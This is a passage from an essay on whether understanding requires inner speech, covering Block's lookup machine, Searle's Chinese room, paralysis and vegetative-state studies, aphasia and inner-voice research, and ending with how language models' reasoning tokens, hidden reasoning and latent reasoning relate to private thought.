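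*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) shows how much a judge could learn in this way. Suppose a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions sensibly. If a judge picks 100 questions at random, the chance that the machine will answer more than three-quarters of them sensibly is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A good score is therefore strong evidence of a general capacity. A machine small enough to fit inside the universe could not store every answer, so if it has this capacity, it must have a more compact way of producing them. Judges in real tests do not pick at random from all possible questions, so those tests give weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

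Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but proposes that intelligence requires the capacity to reply sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already considered a similar proposal and answered that it supports his own view, because a limit on storage is a condition on inner processing. Both seem to be right. Sensible answers can be excellent evidence of the right sort of processing, but only because the answers and the processing are different things.

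A judge may ignore this difference in inner workings. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, compares her to the judge of a televised cooking competition, who decides by tasting the dishes. He argues that how a system passes the test is irrelevant to her verdict, though he does not deny that inner processing exists or that it matters to cognitive science. But the comparison also shows the limits of such verdicts, since a dish that a contestant had secretly bought from a restaurant would taste just as good and tell us nothing about whether he could cook.

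### The people who wrote the table, and the hour running out

Block agrees with another common reply, that the intelligence in the machine's answers is that of the people who wrote them, so it is no objection to him. It would be a better objection if the answers revealed an intelligent speaker somewhere else, as a voice on a two-way radio does. But a person on a radio hears the question, whereas the programmers never hear what anyone asks the machine and may have died before the conversation began. Block also imagines an identical machine that came into existence by a cosmic accident. It would give the same answers, although no programmer had ever thought of them, and it would be no more intelligent. The story is far-fetched, but that does not matter if the dispute is about what is possible.

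Block argues that his point doesn't apply to every computer, even though programmers write the instructions for all of them. In his view, if a programmer gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, what it then worked out would be its own, much as our thoughts are our own although our parents brought us up. But when the lookup machine prints a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that remark and put it on the tape.

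McDermott has a more interesting defence of the machine. If engineers had a program that modelled a whole human mind, they could convert it into a table automatically, with the methods programmers already use to trade memory for speed. Nobody would have to imagine any conversations. McDermott argues that if we thought the original program had mental states, we could not simply dismiss the idea that the table had them too. He is right that "it is only a table" is a weak argument. But the conversion guarantees only that the answers stay the same, and the dispute is about whether the thinking survives too. If a calculator printed every product up to 1,000 × 1,000, the sheets would give the same answers without multiplying.

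The remaining objection is that the machine stops after an hour and a person does not. This one does bear on possibility, because it denies that the machine has the same capacity as a person. Block answers that the programmers can choose any length they like, and that no human being could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. One might reply that only accidents such as boredom and death stop a person, whereas the machine stops because it has run out of tape. A pupil who can multiply has a method that works for numbers nobody has tried, and with enough time and paper she could go on indefinitely. Block accepts this difference. But we had to explain it by her method, which is part of how she produces her answers.

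*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One might develop this by saying that the machine only types. If someone told it that its kettle was boiling over, it might print "I'll turn it off" and do nothing. But Block extends the example to a robot. Eyes and ears can register only a finite number of differences in a given time, so the programmers could also list every possible series of sights and sounds and store a movement for each. The robot would turn off the kettle for the same reason that the original machine printed "378", and it is no easier to believe that the robot understood the warning.

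### Searle's Chinese room

Block's machine is crude, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding. He rejects what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could print the answer "No" because it contained general information about restaurants.

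Searle asks what it would be like to do the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols are just squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch and more rules, which tell him what symbols to pass out of the room in return.
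4. Without his knowing it, these people call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he passes out answers, and the rules a program.
5. In time he becomes so quick, and the rules become so good, that nobody outside could tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker.
6. The same people give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

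Searle's answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. For the Chinese stories, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since he runs this one without understanding the Chinese. He adds that his point is that a person could follow the rules, however sophisticated, without knowing what the symbols meant, not that two systems can give the same answers by different methods.

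Many people answer Searle with what is known as the systems reply, which says that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, along with the rule book, the batches of symbols and the scrap paper. We don't expect a single part of a person's brain to understand English either.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Some defenders say he would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right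 answers by running a program, and the example was supposed to test whether that is enough.

This last complaint is fair, but memorising the system does not prove as much as Searle believes. He argues that if the man does not understand Chinese, no part of him does, but this does not follow. If part of a listener's mind applies rules of grammar that she could not state, as Pettit suggests, part of a person can do something with language that the person cannot. We also would not expect the man to notice if the memorised system understood. He would know only that he was following many rules, just as a person watching her own brain cells would see only cells.

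The example is persuasive partly because we imagine ourselves in the man's place and notice that the experience of understanding is absent. The man certainly lacks it. But it is doubtful that understanding requires this experience, even in people. A driver can obey a "Keep left" sign while talking to his passenger, perhaps without any experience of understanding it. So the absence of the experience in the man does not settle what the whole system understands.

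Searle argues that more elaborate versions of the case would not produce understanding either. If the program controlled a robot, some of the man's symbols would come from a camera and others would move its legs, but he would not know this. If the program copied the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, the man could carry it out by opening and closing valves in an elaborate set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle believes that understanding depends on what brains are physically able to cause, as making milk depends on the chemistry of lactation. Simulating a brain would not be enough, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer does not make anyone wet. Other materials might produce understanding, but only if they had the same causal powers as brains.

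A simulation of an adding machine, however, does add. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether understanding is more like addition or more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. Searle says that adding machines don't understand the numbers they add. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that understanding is a physical product like milk. Understanding might be a kind of organisation that adding machines are much too simple to have.

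### What the man says to himself

The man in the room has a full mental life. As he works he can say to himself, "This one looks like a little gate, so I need page 90." He understands the rules, and he may feel bored by them or pleased when he finishes a page. Once he has memorised everything, he does all his work on the Chinese symbols in his head. So he has silent speech, unspoken processing and experience, including the experience of understanding English, but he still does not understand Chinese. Block has a simpler case, a man who knows only English and has memorised a stock of Chinese replies. He too could go over them silently all day without learning what any of them meant.

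Being inner does not make an episode sufficient for understanding, even if the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room is correct. The man's silent murmuring would then be part of what made the system work, but a clerk who read every rule aloud would carry out the same program, and the system would understand just as much or as little.

### What is missing, and whether Ryle could accept it

Block thinks the lookup machine lacks the right organisation and that a machine with a better one could be intelligent, whereas Searle thinks the room lacks something that no program could supply. They would agree about the man who had memorised a stock of replies, but not about every system that works by handling symbols. Block holds that some of these systems are intelligent, even if a person inside handles the symbols, as long as the system's states cause one another in the way that our own mental states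 do.

Block's machine is the more serious problem for Gilbert Ryle, who held that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents" and not about causes. The machine passes all the tests that Ryle's parrot would fail. If understanding were only a disposition to pass those tests, the machine would understand.

Ryle could answer that the machine has habits but no skill, since it only plays back stored replies. This describes its defect well. But its replies change with the circumstances just as a skilled speaker's do, so the difference between habit and skill would lie in how it produced its replies, not in anything it said or would have said. Ryle would then have to admit that causes matter. He would do better to say that we learned to use the word "understand" among people, whose answers never come from a table of this size. That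 would justify judging one another by what we say and do, but it would no longer tell us what understanding is.

Ryle can account for Searle's man much more easily. If somebody passed the man a note in Chinese saying that his coat was on fire, he might send back a suitable expression of alarm and stay in his seat. He could not say in English what the story was about, or point to a hamburger when he came to the symbol for one. Ryle could therefore agree that the man does not understand Chinese without mentioning any inner event, because the man lacks most of the abilities of someone who understands it. Only the robot version has these abilities, and it is much less obvious that Searle is right about that version.

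Neither example supports the claim that understanding requires silent speech. Suppose engineers gave Block's machine a second, hidden tape that displayed the words "ten twenty-sevens are 270, four are 108" before the machine printed "378". The machine would have something like a private commentary, but it would understand multiplication no better than before, because the commentary would be one more stored string. By contrast, a person who could think only aloud might have all the richness of processing that Block asks for, because the processing that let her apply what she knew to new cases would not be speech, either aloud or silent.

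The machine could also print its second tape for everyone to read, and it would then appear to reason aloud. This would not be reasoning because, as McDermott notes, the other person's remarks completely determine the machine's next reply, so it does not need to consult anything it has printed. If someone rubbed out the "270" before a pupil had added it to 108, she would have to work it out again, whereas the machine would still print "378" if its "270" were rubbed out.

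## Evidence from people whose speech and understanding come apart

Block's machine and the villagers who think only aloud are imaginary. Every living person has unspoken processing, so no experiment can show what would happen to someone's understanding without it. However, drugs and brain injuries have left some people able to understand but unable to move, others able to reason with hardly any language, and a few able to speak fluently with no sign of understanding.

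### Watson's theory and a paralysed anaesthetist

John B. Watson founded behaviourism, the school that held psychologists should study only observable behaviour. Many readers thought he believed that thinking is only tiny movements of the larynx and tongue. Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, denied that he had ever really held this view and blamed his own loose writing for the confusion. He still called thinking "largely a verbal process", but said that a shrug, a raised eyebrow or the finger movements of a deaf signer could replace words. He added that a man who has lost some of his organs thinks with the ones he has left.

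Watson saw no reason to suppose that thinking changes its character when we can no longer observe it. He imagined handing a friend a gold cigarette case that opens only by a secret spring, watching him fumble with it for two minutes, and then leaving him alone in a room. Half an hour later the friend comes out with the case open and unscratched, and we assume that he went on fumbling as he had before. Watson applied the same reasoning to thinking, which children mostly do aloud, some adults do while moving only their lips, and most adults do without visible movement.

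Watson also had some evidence from his colleague Karl Lashley, who recorded people's tongue movements and found that thinking a sentence produced much the same tracing as whispering it, only smaller. But the two tracings no longer matched if the person did other work in between. Watson explained this by saying that people can form the same word with many combinations of muscles. That may be true, but it means his theory fits the tracings whether or not they match.

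A better test would be to stop the movements and see whether thinking stops too. Watson proposed tying down the fingers and arms of a deaf person who thinks in signs, then giving them arithmetic to do. Researchers later ran a more drastic experiment, though not to test Watson. Anaesthetists had started to use curare, which blocks the signals from nerves to muscles, and some believed that it also dulled the brain. *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine* (Smith, Brown, Toman and Goodman, 1947) describes how Smith, an anaesthetist, took about two and a half times the dose that would stop his breathing while his colleagues ventilated him. He signalled answers to their questions for as long as he could move any muscle. After he recovered, he could accurately describe what they had said and done while he could not move at all.

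This was only one man, and the evidence about the time when he was completely paralysed comes from his memory. It is much more likely that he understood his colleagues at the time than that he stored the sounds of their voices and made sense of them later, because nobody can remember a long stretch of meaningless sound that well. Watson could have said that Smith was thinking with his heart and glands, which still worked, but it is hard to see how they could encode a sentence.

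Six more volunteers went through something similar between 2006 and 2008. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) describe how an inflated cuff kept the paralysing drug out of one of each volunteer's arms, so that the volunteers could communicate and do tasks for up to 18 minutes. After the researchers let the cuff down, the volunteers could not respond at all, so Watson could not have attributed any further thinking to the free hand. In a related experiment, described in *Visual Experiences during Paralysis*, Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues asked six paralysed volunteers to look back and forth between the investigators' faces, which they could try to do only if they had understood the request.

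Watson was right that muscles are often active while people think. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) describes recordings from 98 people doing mental tasks. Some of the electrical activity at the scalp came from muscles rather than the brain. But four other people did mental tasks while a drug blocked their muscles, so muscle activity seems to accompany thinking without being necessary for it.

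These experiments refute the theory that silent speech consists of small movements, but they do not show that people can understand without silent speech. Smith may have talked to himself silently the whole time, since curare paralyzes the tongue but does not stop the brain from preparing words.

Paralysis can make an aware person seem unaware to bystanders, and also on some tests of brain activity. Halder and colleagues trained a computer program to distinguish awake people from sedated ones by their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, then tested it on five-second recordings of the same volunteers awake and paralysed. When the program used a popular measure of the signal's complexity, it classed none of these recordings as coming from someone aware. When it used the strength of the alpha rhythm, a slow wave of about ten cycles a second, it classed 93% of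 them correctly. The complexity measure had apparently been picking up muscle activity as well as brain activity. With only six volunteers, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a measure that misses every awake person in the sample can't be relied on to show that a silent patient is unaware.

### Following commands without moving

Doctors face this problem with patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes, sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness. In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a road accident. They scanned her brain while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. When they mentioned tennis, activity rose in an area people use to plan movements. When they mentioned the house, it rose in areas people use to find their way around. Her activity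 looked the same as that of 12 healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered these patterns automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, until they told her to rest, and it occurred in areas that deal with movement and places. They also played sentences such as "The man played tennis" to a healthy volunteer who was not asked to imagine anything, and found no lasting activity in these areas.

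Owen and colleagues call the patient's responses "impossible to explain in terms of automatic brain processes", which is too strong a claim for a control test on one volunteer. The length of the responses is better evidence, and a later experiment is more convincing still. *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2010) reports that five of 54 patients tested could produce these patterns on request. The researchers asked one of the five to imagine tennis for "yes" and the house for "no", then asked him six questions about his family and life. He answered five correctly and gave no clear response to the other. The word "tennis" could not have triggered these answers, because the questions did not contain it.

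*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from six centres on 353 adults with severe brain injuries to estimate how common such patients are. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside and, within a week, gave the patient commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during a brain scan, an EEG or both.

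| Patients | Number | Responded to commands on a scan or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| In a coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Showing some awareness, but not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visibly following commands or speaking intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients who could not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) did follow them in a way that only instruments could detect. People sometimes quote this figure for the wrong group. *Can she hear me?* gives a rate of up to one in four for patients diagnosed with a vegetative state, but Bodien and colleagues found a rate of one in five among those in a coma or vegetative state.

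The bottom row of the table is the most important for judging the tests. Most of the patients who could visibly follow commands failed to do so on the scan or EEG. The tests are harder than following a bedside command, since a patient has to remember the instruction and keep imagining for minutes. Even among healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% passed, depending on the study, so a patient who fails may still understand perfectly well.

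It is harder to say how far we should trust a pass. The researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, but the scan and the EEG agreed little more often than by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness comes and goes, or that the two methods measure different things. False alarms would also lower the agreement. Of the patients without visible responses who had both tests, 36 of 79 passed at least one, compared with 24 of 162 who had only one test. A second test gives a patient another chance to show that she understands, but it also adds another chance of a false alarm. The pass rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways, so the overall rate of 25% is not a good estimate for brain-injured patients in general.

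Still, some of these patients almost certainly understood what the staff told them, even though they gave no overt response. The evidence is nevertheless a kind of performance, since the scanner showed that the patient did one thing when someone mentioned tennis and another when someone mentioned the house. People who think of understanding as an ability can accept this, because she still had the ability and had lost only her means of showing it. As far as anyone knows, she wasn't talking to herself either, since imagining a tennis match takes no words.

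Whether she had an experience of understanding is a further inference. The driver who obeys "Keep left" in the middle of a conversation may have had none, but it is hard to believe that anyone could imagine tennis for half a minute on request so absent-mindedly. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes a separate group of patients whose brains process language but who show no evidence of doing so consciously. They follow no commands, even covertly. Their unspoken processing may be part of what a listener needs to understand, but it gives little reason to say that they do understand.

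### Reasoning with little language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, and its effects vary widely. W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived* describes Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient of the French surgeon Paul Broca. Leborgne had lost his speech 21 years earlier and could say only "tan". But hospital staff saw that he could understand speech, point to objects people named and answer questions about numbers by holding up the right number of fingers. Nobody tested him as a modern psychologist would, and patients can guess a lot from tone and gesture, though a number would be hard to guess. So a person can lose nearly all overt speech and still understand, but this case doesn't show whether Leborgne still had silent speech.

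People with global aphasia are more useful here because they have lost almost all ability to understand language as well as produce it. Someone who cannot understand a spoken sentence is unlikely to be reasoning in silent ones. In *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing*, Fedorenko and Varley (2016) report that such people can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, work out what another person is thinking and find their way around.

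Rosemary Varley and colleagues' *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), one of the studies behind this claim, tested three men with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably work out who did what to whom in sentences like "The dog chased the boy", where either noun could be the subject. But they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and they could solve sums with brackets, where the order of the steps matters. The sums were in written digits, so the men had a record in front of them. Their success is compatible with Munroe's view that a person who multiplies in her head needs to keep the carried 2 somewhere, but much harder to reconcile with the idea that people carry out each step in words.

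Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*, add evidence from brain scans of healthy people. The areas that respond strongly when someone reads or hears a sentence respond little when the same person does arithmetic or solves a logic problem. Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude that people do not need language for any kind of thinking that researchers have tested.

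This is good evidence that adults can reason without silent speech, but not that they can understand sentences without it, because these patients do not understand sentences very well. A man who can subtract written digits may have no idea what a nurse means when she asks how many tablets are left. He may also have needed words to learn arithmetic at school, even though he no longer needs them to do it.

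### People who report little silent speech

Some healthy people say that they hardly ever talk to themselves silently, and they understand what others tell them as well as anybody. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little silent speech with 47 who reported a lot. They gave them four tasks:

- Remembering short lists of words in order. People with little silent speech did worse.
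- Looking at two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and saying whether their names rhyme. They did worse on this too.
- Switching between adding and subtracting. The groups did about equally well, though psychologists had thought that people remind themselves silently which one comes next.
- Judging whether two pictures matched, where knowing what kind of animal each one showed could affect the answer. Again, silent speech made no difference.

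The two tasks on which the groups differed depend on the sounds of words. Someone looking at a sock and a clock has to recall the sound of both names to notice that they rhyme, and the easiest way to remember a list is to keep repeating it. Among participants who said they had talked aloud during the memory task, the difference disappeared. The researchers had not told anyone to talk aloud, so those who chose to may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is what Ryle would expect, since he held that saying something aloud does the same job as saying it silently.

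These people reported having little silent speech rather than none, and people may misjudge how much they talk to themselves. But the differences in rhyming and memory suggest that the reports were at least partly right. Silent speech seems to be one way of keeping words in memory, so it may help someone follow long instructions, but it doesn't seem to be part of understanding them.

### Fluent speech without comprehension

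In the cases so far, people understood or reasoned better than their speech suggested. People with Wernicke's aphasia, by contrast, speak easily and with normal rhythm but have great difficulty understanding others. Their speech is full of wrong and invented words, and most of them still understand some of what they hear, so they don't show that anyone can talk sense without understanding.

*Isolation of the Speech Area* by Geschwind, Quadfasel and Segarra (1968) describes a clearer example, a young woman who suffered severe brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. In the years before her death, she never said anything of her own and never showed that she understood a word. But she repeated what people said to her and often completed familiar phrases, answering "Ask me no questions" with "I'll tell you no lies". She also learned songs released after her injury. When the researchers examined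 her brain after she died, they found that the speech areas were largely intact but that damage had cut them off from much of the rest of the brain.

Whitaker (1976) describes a similar patient in *A Case of the Isolation of the Language Function*, a woman with dementia who also echoed other people's sentences. If a sentence contained a small grammatical mistake, she often corrected it as she repeated it, but she repeated nonsense unchanged. Some unspoken process in her must have analysed the grammar of what she heard. This processing was fairly sophisticated, but it was not enough for her to understand the sentences.

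These women don't contradict Ryle's account, because they would fail the same tests as his parrot. Nobody has found a person who can keep up a sensible conversation on unfamiliar subjects without understanding any of it. Such a person may be possible, but the fact that nobody has found one explains why we can usually treat people's good answers as proof that they understand.

### What speaking aloud changes

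Watson thought that psychologists could learn more by asking people to think aloud than by asking them to observe their own minds. He gives an example from his lodgings, where a visiting colleague was puzzled by a curved metal pan on a stand near the bathroom. Watson asked him to solve the puzzle aloud. The man suggested an invalid's table, but decided it would never hold a tray of dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was an inventor. The following evening, Watson mentioned that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser. The next morning the man suggested that the pan was for washing a baby, remembered that there was no baby, noticed that the curve would fit a person's neck, and realized that the pan was for washing hair.

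Watson compares the man's false starts to those of a rat in a maze. The man said that the pan was curved at one end, and then that the curve would fit a neck. He did not say how he got from a curve to a neck, and he probably could not have. Like the pupil who announced that four twenty-sevens are 108, he relied on unspoken processing between one remark and the next.

If thinking aloud were a different kind of thinking from thinking silently, we would expect it to affect how accurately people reason. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, predicted that it would not affect accuracy as long as people only voiced what they were already thinking. Asking people to explain their thoughts could affect accuracy, because they would have to think about things they otherwise would not.

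Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, which combines 94 comparisons of people who spoke as they worked with people who worked silently, about 3,500 participants in total. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (the correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no effect). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who were silent. Both groups of speakers tended to take longer.

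This also supports Ryle's view of thinking aloud, but it is weaker evidence about someone who could think *only* aloud. The participants could still talk to themselves silently, and they may have rehearsed, checked or rejected much that they never voiced.

Explaining can also help people understand what they read. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave a passage about blood circulation to 24 pupils aged about thirteen or fourteen. They asked 14 pupils to explain each line to themselves after reading it, while the other ten read the passage twice. The pupils who explained the lines learned more. All of those who explained the most ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, but many of the others did not.

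Suppose the passage says that a wall divides the heart into two sides. A pupil who only reads the sentence may be able to repeat it. Another might stop and say that the wall must keep blood that has picked up oxygen from mixing with blood that hasn't. She has inferred something the sentence did not state, and making such inferences is part of understanding it.

The groups were small, but Bisra and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 comparisons and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. On a bell curve, that would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. Chi and her colleagues did not compare pupils who explained aloud with pupils who explained silently, so the benefit may come from explaining rather than from speaking. Either way, a pupil sometimes comes to understand something by reasoning about it,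 so her reasoning is not only a sign of what she already understood.

### How speech becomes silent

Watson and Ryle believed children think aloud before they think silently, but neither had studied how the change happens. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had, and in *Thought and Language* (1934) he argues that children first use speech to communicate with others, then talk aloud to themselves as they play or solve problems, and finally do this silently. Psychologists now call the middle stage private speech. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had regarded it as a sign of immaturity that dies out as children learn to take account of their listeners, whereas Vygotsky thought it continues silently.

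He tested this by making children's tasks harder. For example, a child who was about to draw would find that the pencil he needed was missing. Children then talked to themselves almost twice as much as usual. One child who couldn't find a blue pencil told himself that he would use the red one and wet it to make it darker. This makes sense if children use private speech to work out what to do, but it is hard to explain if private speech is only a failure to talk to others.

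Vygotsky also found that children talked to themselves much less when he put them among other children who were deaf or spoke a foreign language. He concluded that they had not yet fully separated talking to themselves from talking to other people. A child of this age seems to need at least the appearance of an audience, even though he is the one who uses what he says.

Vygotsky found that children's private speech becomes shorter and harder for others to follow as they get older. By about seven, a child leaves out whatever he already knows he is talking about. Watson had assumed that speech continues unchanged when we can no longer observe it, in which case children should go from talking to whispering to silence with the same sentences throughout. If Vygotsky is right, thinking in words changes as it goes silent, though it still comes from talking with others.

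A four-year-old may be the closest real case to the villagers who think only aloud. If Vygotsky is right about when silent speech develops, she has little of it, but she can follow a story, carry out a request and notice when her father has skipped a page. These abilities require a great deal of unspoken processing, but they don't seem to require silent speech, unless she has more of it than Vygotsky supposed.

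### People who have never spoken

Smith, Leborgne and the patients in the scanner had all talked for years before they fell silent, so they may have been using abilities that people can acquire only by speaking. However, *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (Lenneberg, 1962) describes an eight-year-old boy who understood English even though he had been unable to speak from birth. He could not control the movements that speech requires, but he carried out spoken instructions and answered questions about short stories by nodding or shaking his head. So a person can understand speech without ever having spoken.

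In *Unimpaired Short-Term Memory and Rhyme Judgement in Congenitally Speechless Individuals*, Bishop and Robson (1989) found that people who had never been able to speak could judge rhymes as well as comparable people who could. People with little silent speech find this task hard, so the result suggests that someone can have silent speech without ever having spoken aloud. The participants were not an example of Wittgenstein's people who talk only silently, because they grew up among speakers and had other ways to communicate. But the result counts against the idea that each person must learn to talk aloud before she can talk silently; it may be enough that other people talk to her.

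Adults with aphasia can reason about other people's beliefs without much language, but language may have helped them learn how. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had grown up with little language came together in new schools from the late 1970s and created a sign language, which later pupils made richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, found that adults who had learned the earlier form were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. The older signers improved after learning more signs for thinking and knowing.

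Lenneberg's boy could nod, point and pick things up, and the Nicaraguan signers had acted among other people all their lives. Nobody has comparable evidence about a being that has never acted in any way, and even brain scans of one would be hard to interpret. Owen and his colleagues could tell what their patient was doing because her brain activity matched that of 12 people who could say afterwards that they had imagined playing tennis. She had also spent more than twenty years learning what people mean by "tennis". In a patient who had never moved or communicated, the same pattern might mean something else, and there would be no earlier behaviour to check it against.

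## What a language model can and cannot keep out of its output

Doctors needed a scanner to find out that a silent patient was following their instructions, and even then they could only compare her brain activity with other people's. Engineers who have a language model's weights can examine it much more closely. They can record every activation, and they can run the model again on the same text and get the same activations. We can therefore say fairly exactly what a model can keep out of its output.

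### One token at a time

Suppose somebody asks a model to name a colour. The program that runs the model then goes through these steps:

1. It passes the text so far through the network. The text and the weights fix every activation.
2. The activations fix a probability for each possible next token, say 60% for "blue", 30% for "red" and 10% for "green".
3. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything up to 0.6 would give "blue", but it draws 0.72, which falls in the range for "red".
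4. It adds "red" to the text, throws the random number away and goes back to the first step.

The only random step is drawing each token, and the program keeps nothing from the draw except the token. Programs usually store some activations from earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. As Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, the tokens and the weights determine everything in this store, so it is not a private memory, though it can look like one. If an engineer deleted it, the program could rebuild it from the text, apart from tiny rounding differences.

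A standard model therefore has a great deal of private computation but no private information, as long as "text" means everything the network reads, including instructions or reasoning the user never sees. A model asked to think of the capital of France without naming it can do so as well as anyone, because the request determines the answer and the model can work it out again whenever it needs to. Thinking of any city it likes is harder. A person who silently picks Lima remembers it, but the model has nowhere to keep an arbitrary choice it has not written down.

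### Whether thinking requires a private choice

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, conclude that language models cannot think "in feature space", meaning in their activations. They imagine asking a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors and keep the choice to itself. The chatbot replies that it has chosen. If it has, it should now assign one option a higher probability than the others.

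They define a thought as hidden information that affects the output and that the observable input does not determine. They measure it with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(State; Output | Text) = H(Output | Text) − H(Output | State, Text)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a woman has silently chosen rock. Someone who has only heard the conversation considers rock, paper and scissors equally likely, so his uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If he could also read her mind, he would have no uncertainty, so the measure is 1.58 − 0 = 1.58. A model that gives the three options equal probabilities also leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Looking at its activations does not reduce this, because the text already determines them, so the measure is 1.58 − 1.58 = 0. The measure is zero for every model whose text determines its state, however good the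 model is.

The mathematics is correct, but the measure is a poor test of thinking. Suppose a pupil multiplies 27 by 14 in her head and never makes a mistake. We know from the question that she will say "378", so reading her mind would not make us any more certain of her answer, and the measure is zero for her too. If she sometimes made mistakes, the measure would be above zero, but surely she doesn't have to be unreliable to think. Jahrens and Martinetz leave out whatever the input determines to exclude reflexes and habits, but working out a product is neither.

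The measure also depends on what we count as text. As a remedy, Jahrens and Martinetz propose giving the model a random list of numbers at the start of each conversation and training it to make choices that go with the list. The model would then have information hidden from a user who could not see the list. But if we counted the list as part of the text, the measure would be zero again, although the model would be working in the same way. So the measure shows whether a system has information that a particular observer does not. Playing rock, paper, scissors requires such hidden information, but there is no obvious reason why following a recipe or a proof should.

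Jahrens and Martinetz also argue that a model without private choices wastes effort. Asked to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0, it might factor the equation as (x − 1)(x − 3) = 0 or use the quadratic formula. Until its output commits it to one method, it has to prepare for both, which leaves less computation for the one it ends up using. That may well be inefficient, but it doesn't rule out thinking, since a chess player weighing two moves is also thinking. And a model that writes out its reasoning can write "factor it" and then concentrate on factoring.

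### Four places to reason

Models can do their work between question and answer in four ways, and arguments about "hidden reasoning" often confuse the last two.

| Design | Where the intermediate steps are | Who can read them | Random draws before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | In the activations | Nobody directly | None |
| Written reasoning in view | In the text | The user and the company | One for each token |
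| Written reasoning hidden from the user | In the text | The company | One for each token |
| Latent reasoning | In activations that go through the network again | Nobody directly | Usually none |

Companies often show users little of what a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that developers cannot see the reasoning tokens, though they still take up space in the context window, the stretch of text the model can read at once. In a worked example in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of the 148 tokens a model produced were reasoning that did not appear in its final message. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, users of the Claude 4 models saw a summary of the reasoning but paid for all of it.

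Reasoning that a company hides from the user is still text. The program sampled it one token at a time and fed each token back into the network. The company could print it out, and someone who knew the language could read it, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. It is like notes that Turing's clerk keeps in a locked drawer, which he has to read as anyone else would, even though his visitors can't see them.

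Activations are hidden even when nobody restricts access to them, because a reader cannot understand a list of several thousand numbers until researchers work out what it represents.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

When an ordinary model writes a reasoning step, only the token it has drawn goes back to the first layer of the network. Engineers have built models without this bottleneck. One design, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds back the list of numbers from the last layer in place of a token. Another, the looped transformer, sends the numbers for the whole text through the same layers repeatedly.

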